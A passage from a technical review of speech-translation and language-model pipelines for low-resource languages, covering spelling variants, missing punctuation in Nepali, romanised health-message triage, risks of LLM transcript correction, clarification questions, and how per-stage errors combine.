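Normalising the spelling made no measurable difference, since the scores varied less between versions than between repeated runs of the same system. But the sentences came from a literary journal whose spelling is already fairly consistent, so the rules had little to change. The scores are also higher than the 29.00 that NLLB got on this test before any tuning, so Meoli and Wdowiak had probably tuned it on each version first. If so, the model had already been trained on the spelling it was given.

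Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *5-Dialects-BN*, changed the script. They gave seven language models the same sentences in Bengali script and in Latin letters, from five regional dialects and standard Bangla, and asked for English translations. With a plain instruction and no examples, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 46.4 BLEU to 40.1, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 38.0 to 24.6. (When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, both models got higher BLEU on the Latin text, although chrF++ and COMET still favoured Bengali script.)

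They also tried three systems for writing Bangla in Latin letters. Gemini's chrF++ scores were 4.2, 4.6 and 8.9 points lower with these systems than with Bengali script. The words and script are the same in all three, so the choice of spelling alone changes the score by almost five points.

Jawad and colleagues attribute most of the loss to ambiguity, because the Latin spelling merges sounds that Bengali letters distinguish, such as long and short vowels. Splitting the text into more pieces can't be the main reason, since the Latin text generally needed no more pieces per character than the Bengali, and often fewer. When they converted the Latin text back to Bengali script by rule, Gemini's chrF++ fell further, from 57.8 to 55.6, compared with 62.1 for the original. Repairing a recogniser's script can improve translation, but only if the wrong script still holds enough information to recover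 the words.

Translators also differ greatly in how much they tolerate. Peters and Martins estimated how many COMET points each would lose, from French into English, if every word contained a typing error:

| | Clean text | Two letters swapped | One letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, French–English only) | 89.2 | −66.0 | −33.0 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | 89.3 | −20.8 | −5.4 |
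| TowerInstruct (7 billion) | 89.6 | −27.6 | −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5 | −5.9 | −1.4 |

The four systems perform almost equally on clean text, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal the difference. Size doesn't fully explain it, because M2M, a 1.2-billion-parameter multilingual translator, lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size lost little.

These results suggest that a modern translation system will handle many odd spellings in French. They are weaker evidence about Pidgin or Rohingya, because all the languages tested have huge amounts of training text. Random typos are also a poor model of spelling variants, which usually keep the word's sound and appear in at least some of what people write.

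There is therefore little direct evidence. None of these experiments respells correctly recognised words in ways that readers accept and then compares the translations. Such a test would take little work, because the variant lists made for OIWER already contain the respellings.

### Missing punctuation in Nepali

*Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (Chongbang, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence for another loss that recogniser accuracy doesn't show. The paper is about Nepali, which has a conventional spelling, so inconsistent spelling is mostly not a factor.

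Both components of the system performed respectably when tested separately. The recogniser, a version of Meta's Wav2Vec2 tuned on Nepali, had a word error rate of 16.8% and a character error rate of 2.7% on a public collection of read speech. The translator was a MarianMT model trained first on 708,000 filtered sentence pairs from the web, then on about 5 million synthetic pairs, and finally on 210,875 pairs by human translators. It scored 29.0 BLEU on FLORES-200, a standard translation test, about 8 points above the previous best score cited in the paper.

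The recogniser writes no punctuation, whereas the translator had learned from punctuated text. To measure the effect without any speech, they removed the punctuation from correct Nepali sentences and translated them again:

| Test set | BLEU with punctuation | BLEU without | chrF++ with | chrF++ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, test part | 29.04 | 23.13 | 58.14 | 55.25 |
| FLORES-200, development part | 28.48 | 24.12 | 58.07 | 56.11 |
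| Tatoeba | 39.66 | 28.40 | 55.73 | 51.16 |

Every word was correct, and the translator still lost between 4 and 11 points of BLEU.

The test of the whole pipeline used 300 sentences written for the purpose, each recorded by three people, which gave 900 clips. Half the sentences were simple statements, and the rest were questions, commands, complex sentences and sentences with names. The recogniser did much worse on these clips, with a word error rate of 37.4% and a character error rate of 13.8%, possibly because its main training set contained no clips longer than five seconds.

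They compared three configurations. The first sent the recogniser's output straight to the translator. The other two first passed it through a version of Google's mT5 that they had trained to add commas and full stops. In one of these, they deleted all the spaces beforehand and had the model restore the word boundaries too, because the recogniser sometimes ran words together. Three of the authors rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which configuration had produced them.

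| | BLEU | chrF++ | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser straight to translator | 31.48 | 51.84 | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Spaces deleted, then spaces and punctuation restored | 32.77 | 51.05 | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Spaces kept, punctuation restored | 36.38 | 54.56 | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The recogniser produced the same words in all three cases, so its WER was the same. A team that tracked only WER would have missed a difference of 4.9 BLEU points.

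Chongbang and colleagues conclude that readers get a noticeably better translation, but the ratings improved by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. One reason for the contrast may be that BLEU counts a full stop as a word. BLEU multiplies the score of an output shorter than the reference by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. For a five-word reference with a full stop, r is 6. If the translation has all five words right but no full stop, c is 5 and the factor is e^(−0.2), or 0.82, so a translation that readers would call perfect scores 82 out of 100.

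If the translator tends to omit the final full stop when its input has none, part of the gain is just restored full stops. The ratings by sentence type fit this explanation. Adequacy barely changed for simple statements (3.94 to 3.96) but rose from 3.18 to 3.44 for complex sentences and from 3.17 to 3.42 for commands. Readers do seem to benefit, but mainly in sentences where punctuation matters.

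Names were an exception, with an adequacy of 3.89 when the model rebuilt the word boundaries and 3.27 in both other configurations. That result comes from only 30 sentences, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Training the translator on unpunctuated text might make the extra model unnecessary. Dhar and colleagues used data with punctuation only in the translations, so tuning on that data should teach a translator to add punctuation. Their paper doesn't measure how much this helped.

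### When the translator has little data for the variety

Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj Bhasha and Magahi are spoken across northern India. People often call them dialects of Hindi and write them in Devanagari, but none has the official standing of standard Hindi. *Speech-to-Speech Machine Translation for Dialectal Variations of Hindi* (Sood, Rajput and Akhtar, 2025) lists inconsistent spelling among the obstacles to translating them. Because there are few translated sentences to train on, the researchers used general language models as translators.

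On clean text, GPT-4o scored between 33 and 48 BLEU into English without any example translations, and between 30 and 38 into Hindi. This is surprising because Hindi is far closer to these varieties than English is. Sood and colleagues attribute the result to the larger amount of English in the models' training. Adding two example translations to the prompt had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37 to 49 for Braj into English, but lowered it from 46 to 38 for Bhojpuri.

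These scores may overstate how well the systems translate a language with unstable spelling. The dialect sentences were spoken, then transcribed by a speech recogniser, and a language model cleaned up the transcripts. Their spelling may therefore suit a language model better than the spelling a Bhojpuri speaker would use.

For the full pipeline, Sood and colleagues tuned Whisper medium on the four varieties and reached a WER of 44–45%. They translated the transcripts with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and synthesised the result. Six people rated 80 recordings for each variety:

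| | Adequacy, synthesiser alone | Adequacy, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Into Hindi | 4.15 | 3.67 |

The pipeline got nearly half the words wrong but lost only 0.15 points in English, which is hard to explain. Perhaps many of the errors were spelling variants. The language model may also have guessed the right words from context, or the raters may have scored fluent output generously. The paper gives neither a lenient error rate nor an automatic translation score for the full pipeline, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. Recognition has probably improved since then. In 2026, Sarvam Audio had an OIWER of 20.9% on Bhojpuri phone calls in the benchmark by Bhogale and colleagues, though with different recordings and scoring.

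Bemba, which over 30% of Zambians speak, gives a clearer comparison. Al Farouq, Wassie and Moslem (2025), in *Bemba Speech Translation*, chained Whisper and NLLB and tuned both. Most of their translation data came from Big-C, a collection of conversations about pictures with Bemba transcripts and English translations. These are the results on its test set for the smallest system:

| | WER | BLEU | chrF++ |
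|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline before tuning | 157.5% | 0.41 | 13.2 |
| Pipeline after tuning | 35.6% | 27.30 | 50.2 |
| Tuned translator with correct transcripts | – | 28.60 | 51.4 |

Before tuning, the pipeline was useless, with a score of 0.41. The recogniser's word error rate was 157.5%, so the translator received almost nothing it could translate, and the score is little guide to how well NLLB could translate Bemba. A larger NLLB model with the same recogniser scored only slightly higher, both before tuning (0.51) and after (27.39).

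After tuning, more than a third of the recogniser's words still counted as wrong, but translations of its output scored only 1.3 BLEU points lower than translations of correct transcripts. This is probably partly because both stages learned from the same Bemba transcripts, so when the recogniser used a Big-C spelling, the translator had already seen it. The conversations also describe everyday scenes, so the surrounding words often indicate the missing one. Al Farouq and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

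The result may not carry over to other kinds of text. Trained on Big-C alone, the translator scored 27.8 on Big-C but 18.1 on FLORES-200, even with correct written Bemba. Adding FLORES-200 development sentences and 20,000 machine-translated pairs to the training data raised the FLORES-200 score to 25.7.

### Changing the text or changing the translator

A spelling converter placed between the stages should target the spelling in the translator's training text, which may not be the official one. The converter can add errors of its own, and the Sicilian results suggest that it doesn't help when the translator already handles the spelling. Peters and Martins found that correcting the input helped strong translators less than weak ones. It also helped less with social media posts than with artificial typos, probably because the posts contained too few errors for the corrections to outweigh the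 errors the corrector added.

Lin and colleagues object that Pidgin has no agreed standard to normalise towards, and that new variants keep appearing. Instead, they changed the translator's training data in a way that needs no new translations. They generated respellings by rule, kept mostly those that sound close to the original word, and added 20,000 respelled sentences to a training set of 29,000. BLEU from Pidgin into English rose modestly, from 32.6 to 33.5. On the Treebank, which the translator hadn't trained on, it rose by 0.7.

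Translation models that work on single characters avoid the problem of rare word pieces, since variant spellings such as *better* and *betta* share their first four letters. *Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects* (2017) found this useful for Swiss German. Such models are slower, however, because a sentence has many more characters than word pieces.

A translation model can also learn from the recogniser's actual mistakes. Teams often tune the model on correct transcripts and their translations, as *GMU Systems for the IWSLT 2025 Low-Resource Speech Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes, and then run it on recogniser output, which contains errors. To make the training data more like this output, a team can transcribe its training recordings with the recogniser and pair the results with the human translations. The recogniser must not have been trained on the same recordings,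 or it will make fewer errors on them than on new speech. With little data, the team can split the recordings into five parts, train the recogniser on four, transcribe the fifth, and repeat until every part has been transcribed.

An early system of this general kind, described in *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* (2018), beat an ordinary translator on every noisy test set. Similar evidence is lacking for languages without standard spelling. Peters and Martins also cite earlier work in which training on noisy text made translations of clean text worse.

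The type of noise also matters. An accepted respelling or a missing full stop usually leaves the meaning recoverable, so the translation system can still learn correct translations from the text, but a wrong word may teach it a false one. If the training data paired the garbled Telugu question about Samar and hunting with the correct translation, "What causes ringworm?", the system might learn to produce "ringworm" whenever someone actually asks about Samar.

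## What language models do with misrecognised and romanised text

A language model can have two roles in a speech pipeline. It can act on the text, by answering a question or sorting a message into a category. It can also correct the recogniser's transcript before another stage uses it.

### Romanised health messages

The most detailed evidence on the first role comes from typed messages. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied a WhatsApp service that an Indian non-profit runs for pregnant women and mothers of newborns. They sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi, Nepali and English. Users wrote 56% of these messages, and over 80% of the Hindi ones, in romanised form.

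Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or lacking sufficient information. Eight language models then did the same, with triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms in the prompt. The five large models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-80B. The others were Mixtral, Qwen2.5-7B and Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages.

The study scores the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the messages the model gave that label that were labelled correctly, and recall (R) is the share of the messages that should have that label that the model found. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and the study averages it over the three labels, weighted by how common each label is.

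Khullar and colleagues first reported that F1 was 5–12 points lower for romanised messages than for those in native script, the figure that *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites. In their revised paper, the gap varies more widely: it is 1–8 points for the five large models, usually larger for the smaller ones, and as high as 24 points in Nepali.

People who type in Latin letters may also ask about different problems. To control for this, the researchers took 453 health prompts that doctors had already graded for urgency and had GPT-4o translate each one into both scripts. Romanised text still scored 5.4 points lower on average. GPT-4o probably spells more regularly than real users, so this test may understate the effect of their romanised spelling.

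The paper also estimates that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at this one organisation:

41 million people × 56% romanised × 8.6% average loss ≈ 1.97 million

This is a rough illustration rather than a forecast. The 41 million includes everyone the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014, many of whom may never have sent a message. The 56% comes from a sample chosen to cover every language, so the share in normal traffic may differ. The 8.6% is a loss in F1, not the share of messages that get a wrong label. The loss also depends on the model, and GPT-4o lost only 2.6 points, which would give about 600,000 errors.

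### Understanding a message and still mislabelling it

Romanised text mostly pushed the models towards "insufficient information". These are the error rates for four of the large models, averaged:

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
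| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |

The most dangerous error, treating an emergency as routine, was actually less common in romanised messages.

The prompt may have contributed to the shift. Its definition of "insufficient information" included poorly written messages, and a model might treat casual romanised spelling as poor writing, although the prompt also had a rule against penalising informality.

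In one case, a user asked in romanised Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month (*8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*). GPT-4o described this as a general inquiry, which should make it a non-emergency, but labelled it "insufficient information". It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script.

To see how often Qwen3-32B understood a romanised message but still chose the wrong label, Khullar and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning Qwen3-32B wrote before each wrong answer. GPT-5.1 assessed only whether Qwen3-32B had understood the message, and judged that it had in 73% of the errors in Hindi, 47% in Punjabi, 39% in Marathi, 34% in Nepali, 26% in Telugu and 19% in Kannada. Choosing the wrong label despite understanding the message was therefore mainly a problem in Hindi, while in Telugu and Kannada the model usually misread the message.

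F1 was still lower in romanised text (70.9) than in native script (74.8) when the model had passed a comprehension test on both versions of a translated prompt. The test allowed small omissions, so missed details may explain part of the difference.

Converting the romanised messages to native script with GPT-4o raised F1 from 75.9 to 80.1 for GPT-4o and from 70.5 to 78.0 for Qwen3-80B, which closed nearly all of the gap. But Jawad and colleagues found that converting romanised Bangla by rule made translation worse. Unlike simple rules, a language model can use context to choose between letters that the Latin spelling merges.

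However, when GPT-4o rewrote every message and reasoned step by step before choosing a label, the share of romanised emergencies it detected fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The share rose to 69.3% when it did this only for messages it had first labelled "insufficient information".

Latin letters aren't a handicap in themselves. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* describes RomanSetu, which deliberately romanises Indian-language text for models trained mostly on English. The romanised text splits into a quarter to half as many pieces as native script, and the models perform as well with it on a range of tasks. But in a model with a vocabulary designed for Indian scripts, romanised text needs 1.84 times as many pieces as native script on average, and 2.58 times as many in Tamil, according to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). Those two figures come from text that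 a program romanised by fixed rules, which is much more regular than what people type.

### What carries over to speech

The romanisation penalty applies to speech only if the recogniser outputs Latin letters, as the smallest versions of Whisper often did for Hindi and Bengali. Even then, the spelling comes from the recogniser's training data rather than from each user's habits, so it may be more consistent. But unlike a typed message, a transcript may contain words that nobody said, and the triage scores don't measure that kind of error.

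Spoken language also differs from typed language in style. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested how these differences affect models in English. Accuracy barely changed when text lost its punctuation and capitals or when numbers were written as words, but casual speech with many fillers lowered it. Adding fillers to clean text cut one Llama model's accuracy to 54.9%, close to its 54.7% on casual speech, but barely affected Phi-4's. When the Llama model failed on the casual version of a school maths problem, it tended to set up the wrong problem rather than make an arithmetic error.

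A language model may therefore work without the punctuation that the Nepali translator needed, but it may benefit from a recogniser that leaves out "um". It is unknown whether this holds for languages with little training text.

Even with a perfect transcript, people using smaller languages would be at a disadvantage. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, reports that every model tested did better on questions in English than in African languages. The difference was 2 percentage points for Gemini and up to 19 for Qwen models.

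### Correcting a transcript

In its second role, the language model usually receives the transcript with an instruction to fix recognition errors. If it receives only the recogniser's top candidate, it has to identify likely errors from what it learned about the language in training. If it receives several candidates, differences between them show where the recogniser was unsure, and one of the candidates may contain the right word.

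The model can either choose a candidate transcript or write a new one. A chosen transcript can be no better than the best candidate. Rewriting can restore words missing from all the candidates, but it can also introduce words the speaker never said.

Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tested both methods on West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. They trained a recogniser on 5.5 hours of speech from Common Voice and gave its five best candidates to several language models. One sentence says that only about twenty people came to an information evening:

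| | |
|---|---|
| Reference | der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn |
| Top candidate | de wine mat sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasje jûn |
| After rewriting by GPT-5.1 | der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn |

None of the five candidates contained *der* at the start or *mar* ("only") anywhere, so choosing among them couldn't have restored either word.

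Common Voice takes much of its text from Wikipedia and other public sources. GPT-5.1 might therefore have seen the test sentences in training and simply remembered them. To check, Hao and colleagues recorded four people reading 203 other sentences. Of these, 103 came from a storybook with no electronic version that the researchers could find, and a native speaker wrote the other 100 for the study. These are the word error rates:

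| | Common Voice | Non-public sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's top candidate | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Best of the five candidates | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.1 (best setting) | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the errors in both cases, so memorised sentences can't explain the gain. When it had to choose a candidate instead, its error rate on Common Voice was 12.1%.

GPT-5.1 could not have memorised the non-public sentences, but the method still depended on its having learned Frisian, which has an official spelling and its own Wikipedia. The same method might help much less with Rohingya. Some of the improvement may also be in spelling rather than recognition. In the example, joining *ynformaasje jûn* into one word removes two of the five errors that WER counts. Hao and colleagues didn't report a lenient score that would separate spelling improvements from recognition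 improvements.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the team tuned on Frisian corrections, left 97% of the Common Voice transcripts unchanged. GPT-5.1 made far more changes, improving 55% of the non-public sentences and making 7.5% worse.

### When correction does damage

An overall error rate can hide this kind of damage. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, split the change into parts:

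Fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / N

N is again the number of words in the reference. If a corrector repairs five words in a 100-word transcript, damages three and leaves the insertions unchanged, WER falls by two points even though the transcript has three new errors.

In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed Russian and English recordings and then corrected its own transcripts. It introduced errors into 13–32% of the previously perfect transcripts when it worked without the audio, but only 1–3% when it had the audio. In the transcript of one medical recording, it changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

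On the medical recordings, overall WER was almost the same whether or not the corrector had the audio, partly because of spelling. Without audio, the corrector often joined words like "post operative", which matched the reference spelling and lowered WER enough to offset the damage it did elsewhere. Voxtral, an open model, rarely edited anything without the audio and didn't show the same pattern, so the damage rate varies between correctors.

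In one case, a recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, and Gemini changed this obvious misspelling to the name of a real drug, the opioid OxyContin. The change didn't affect WER because the word was wrong before and after.

A corrector tends to replace rare words with common ones because common words are more likely in general. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) gives the sentence "Cub bear teased his papa", which the recogniser got right and a language model changed to "asked his papa". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

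P(asked | output) / P(teased | output) = [P(asked) / P(teased)] × [P(output | asked) / P(output | teased)]

If only word frequency and the recogniser's output mattered, the first ratio on the right would be 424 / 7, or about 61. The corrector should then keep "teased" only if the recogniser is more than 61 times as likely to output "teased" when the speaker says "teased" as when the speaker says "asked". A language model also uses the rest of the sentence, but word frequency still biases it towards the common word. The paper reduced this problem by telling the model which words the recogniser was confident about.

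Dialect words are at greater risk because free spelling splits a rare word into several rarer forms, while the equivalent word in the related standard language may appear millions of times. A corrector could therefore turn correctly recognised Bhojpuri into Hindi. The prompt can make this worse. Hao and colleagues' prompt specified proper Frisian grammar, which makes sense for a language with a standard, but the same instruction could erase the regional forms of a language without one. Their study didn't test regional speech, and the other correction experiments didn't measure this effect either.

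Kumar, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Post-ASR Correction in Hindi*, compared a general language model with mT5, a much smaller model that they tuned on more than a million pairs of recogniser output and correct text. Each model received only the top candidate. These are the word error rates for two recognisers:

| | Weaker recogniser | Stronger recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.6% | 18.0% |
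| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 31.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, five examples | 27.1% | 20.9% |
| Tuned mT5 | 23.0% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o mini did more harm to the more accurate transcripts, which had fewer errors to fix and more correct words to change by mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that larger models often made unnecessary changes, substituting plausible words that weren't in the recording. GPT-4o mini did improve the Frisian transcripts, where it had five candidates to compare, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

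Even the tuned mT5 introduced many errors. Among words with rare characters, it corrected 2,254 and introduced errors in 1,129. For numbers in English, it corrected 7 and introduced errors in 17. Few low-resource languages have enough transcribed speech to train such a model.

Checks before and after correction can reduce the errors a language model introduces. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a simple correction prompt raised the character error rate on Mandarin from 5.1% to 53.1%, mostly by adding text. Having the model look for errors first brought the rate down to 8.2%. Further steps, including a check of the final answer, lowered it to 4.7%, slightly below the uncorrected rate. The full process generated about three times as much text as the simple prompt.

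Correcting text is a clearer task when the developers know exactly which spelling they want. Wali and Nisioi (2026), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, tuned models to repair wrong characters and spacing in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. They made more than 400,000 training pairs by adding artificial errors to clean text. A similar model could convert a speech recogniser's spelling to the one a translation model handles, but it would not learn to correct misheard words unless the training pairs included them.

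In *Why Large Language Models Fail for Hausa Educational Content*, Bezaleel and Jim (2026) translated past questions from a West African school-leaving exam into Hausa. They asked language models both to correct errors in the translated and transcribed text and to answer the questions. They report substantial performance gaps for every model, and attribute much of the difficulty to omissions and distortions in the translation. Omissions are particularly hard to correct because a question that is missing the word "not", for example, may still be good Hausa, with nothing to show that its meaning has changed. The study is weaker evidence about speech recognition, because the questions already contained translation errors before anyone turned them into speech. Several of the models were also very small, with one or two billion parameters.

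### Why fluent answers are hard to catch

A developer can easily count blank replies, error messages and answers in the wrong language, but a confident answer to a garbled question shows no obvious sign of failure. For example, Gemini answered "heat" to the misheard ringworm question, and a caller who doesn't know what causes ringworm can't tell that this is wrong.

Fluent answers can also mislead graders. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) includes a Hausa test question about the meaning of *dahu*, a food made from millet. One model replied in fluent Hausa about an organisation that protects animals, and the evaluation rated the answer helpful and high in quality. A reply in Chinese, which any Hausa speaker would have recognised as useless, got a low rating.

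In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors could be dangerous. They typed matched health questions in English and Hausa into five small models that can run on local computers and one leading commercial model. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful). The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The raters disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harmful. The share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models was 38% if such replies are counted and 25% if they are not.

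The exact scores are uncertain because the study used only 12 questions in each language, but the difference between the small models and the commercial one is large. The study also proposes the Dangerous Confidence Rate, the share of answers that are confident, unhedged and clinically wrong. This separates the errors people are likely to act on from those they will probably ignore. Using it for a voice service would require comparing each answer with the question the caller asked, because an answer that is correct for a misrecognised transcript can still be wrong for the caller.

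### Asking the caller to clarify

In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that take audio input ask for clarification when a key word is missing, as people usually do. They replaced the part of each recording needed for the answer with silence or noise. A model scored 1 for asking about the missing information, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 averaged 63%, GPT-4o 25% and Qwen2.5-Omni 1%, although all three answered most of the intact questions correctly. On a set with longer recordings, Gemini fell to 11%. Newer models may do better.

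Those models received the silence or noise, but a language model in a pipeline receives only text. The recogniser may have skipped the gap or filled it with a plausible word, so the pipeline needs another way to detect the silence or noise.

The usual way to find recognition errors is to flag words that the recogniser gave a low probability. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, point out that this can't find a deleted word, since a word that isn't in the transcript has no probability. It also doesn't distinguish a noisy recording from clear speech that contains an unfamiliar word. They trained small detectors on the recogniser's internal activity to identify each problem separately. In clear speech about unfamiliar subjects, their system found 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a confidence score.

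Unstable spelling makes errors harder to detect, because low confidence may only mean that a word has several spellings. Peng and colleagues created the training labels for their detectors by comparing the recogniser's output with reference transcripts. In a language whose words have many spellings, detectors trained this way would learn to flag valid variants as errors. A list of accepted variants, like the one OIWER uses, could prevent this.

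The system then has to ask a question that suits the problem. If there was noise, it can ask the caller to repeat the sentence or move somewhere quieter. If the word was unfamiliar, repeating it probably won't help, and Peng and colleagues' system asks for an explanation or a spelling instead. Spelling is a poor option in Rohingya, since most adults in the 2018 camp survey couldn't read or write. A spoken question such as "Are you asking about a skin disease?" would work better if the synthesiser can say it clearly.

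The caller's reply goes through the same recogniser, which may make the same mistake again. Clarification reduced WER by up to 31% in Peng and colleagues' tests, but a language model simulated the caller and a synthesiser spoke its replies in clean English.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well voice agents collect names, addresses, drug names and similar details over simulated phone calls. When the agents checked a detail they had got wrong, they corrected it only 24–37% of the time. They often kept the error or replaced it with an invented value. A fixed procedure of spelling, reading back and confirming raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three test conditions by 14–31 percentage points and added 21–28 seconds to each call. The simulated callers spoke English, never lost patience and spelled accurately whenever the agent asked, so corrections will probably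 succeed less often with callers who can't spell their words.

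## Measuring how losses combine across the pipeline

Suppose a recogniser handles 90% of questions correctly, a translator 85% and a language model 90%. If their failures are independent, the share of callers who get a right answer is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.69. The service therefore fails almost one caller in three, even though no stage fails more than 15% of the time. Engineers use the same rule for machines that need every part to work.

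The three failure rates limit the pipeline's success rate even if the failures aren't independent. If every failure falls on a different question, the pipeline fails on 10% + 15% + 10% of questions and succeeds on 65%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it succeeds on 85%, the success rate of its worst stage. These limits assume that each stage works as well in the pipeline as in its own test and that a failure at any stage makes the answer wrong, but neither assumption is generally true.

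### Why the success rates don't simply multiply

Developers usually test a translation model on text that people wrote, but in the pipeline it receives a speech recogniser's output, which may be harder to translate even when the words are right. In the Nepali pipeline described in *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT*, for example, restoring punctuation raised BLEU by 4.9 points without changing the recognised words.

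Correct parts can combine into a wrong result. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built answers to long additions by splitting the numbers into blocks, having a small model add each pair of blocks, and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both are correct, so testing the blocks separately would find no error, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the method doesn't carry the 1 from one block to the next.

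The same questions also tend to be hard for every stage. A rare place name, for instance, may cause trouble for the recogniser, the translator and the language model. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, with these success rates:

| | Recogniser | Translator | Language model | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Hard half | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
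| Average | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Each stage has the same average as before, and the pipeline's overall success rate is slightly above 0.69 because the failures overlap. But people with hard questions get a right answer less than half the time. If most of them speak one dialect, the service may be of little use to that group even though its overall success rate looks tolerable.

Later stages can also repair errors. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, studied how well language models correct recognition errors and proposed a new measure for recognisers that feed such models. *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors* (2019) found that substituted words harmed neural translation most, inserted words less, and deleted words least. Two recognisers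 with the same WER can therefore harm translation to different degrees.

How much a stage can repair depends on the information it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split maths word problems among four language-model stages and put a wrong number into the first stage's output. Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when each later stage received only the previous stage's message, and 69% when all the later stages also received the original problem. The experiment used text and an unusually severe fault, but a speech pipeline has the same weakness because its later stages don't receive the recording.

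The usual scores for each stage aren't success rates, so multiplying them doesn't give the reliability of the whole pipeline. The better of the two Telugu recognisers that Akkiraju and colleagues tested had a word error rate of 30%. If each word independently had a 70% chance of being right, only 8% of seven-word questions would be transcribed correctly. Yet on 83% of the questions, Gemini's answer scored the same with the recogniser's transcript as with a perfect one.

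### Replacing one stage's output with correct text

A team can measure all the losses in the same units by scoring only the final output. It runs the pipeline several times on the same questions, each time replacing the output of some stages with correct versions made by people.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a system that captions photographs. One component lists the things in the picture, a second writes candidate captions from the list, and a third picks the best caption. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and asked workers to rate the final captions for 1,000 images:

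| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| List of things in the picture | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Candidate captions | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Better lists did not help more than better choices, contrary to what the designers had expected. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the 29.1 points gained from correcting everything.

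A correction can also make the final output worse. In one image-captioning pipeline, the first component's list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included a computer. After workers removed the computer, the caption mentioned a person instead of the bear, because the second component treated a bear in glasses as unlikely. Later components may have adapted to the usual mistakes of earlier ones, so improving the recogniser may not improve the pipeline's output.

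For a chain of recogniser, translator and language model, the team needs four runs:

1. Give the language model the human transcript. This is the oracle score.
2. Give it the recogniser's transcript. The drop from the oracle score is the recogniser's loss.
3. Translate the human transcript by machine and give the language model the translation. The drop is the translator's loss.
4. Run the full chain. The drop is the total loss.

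The interaction is what remains:

Interaction = total loss − (recogniser's loss + translator's loss)

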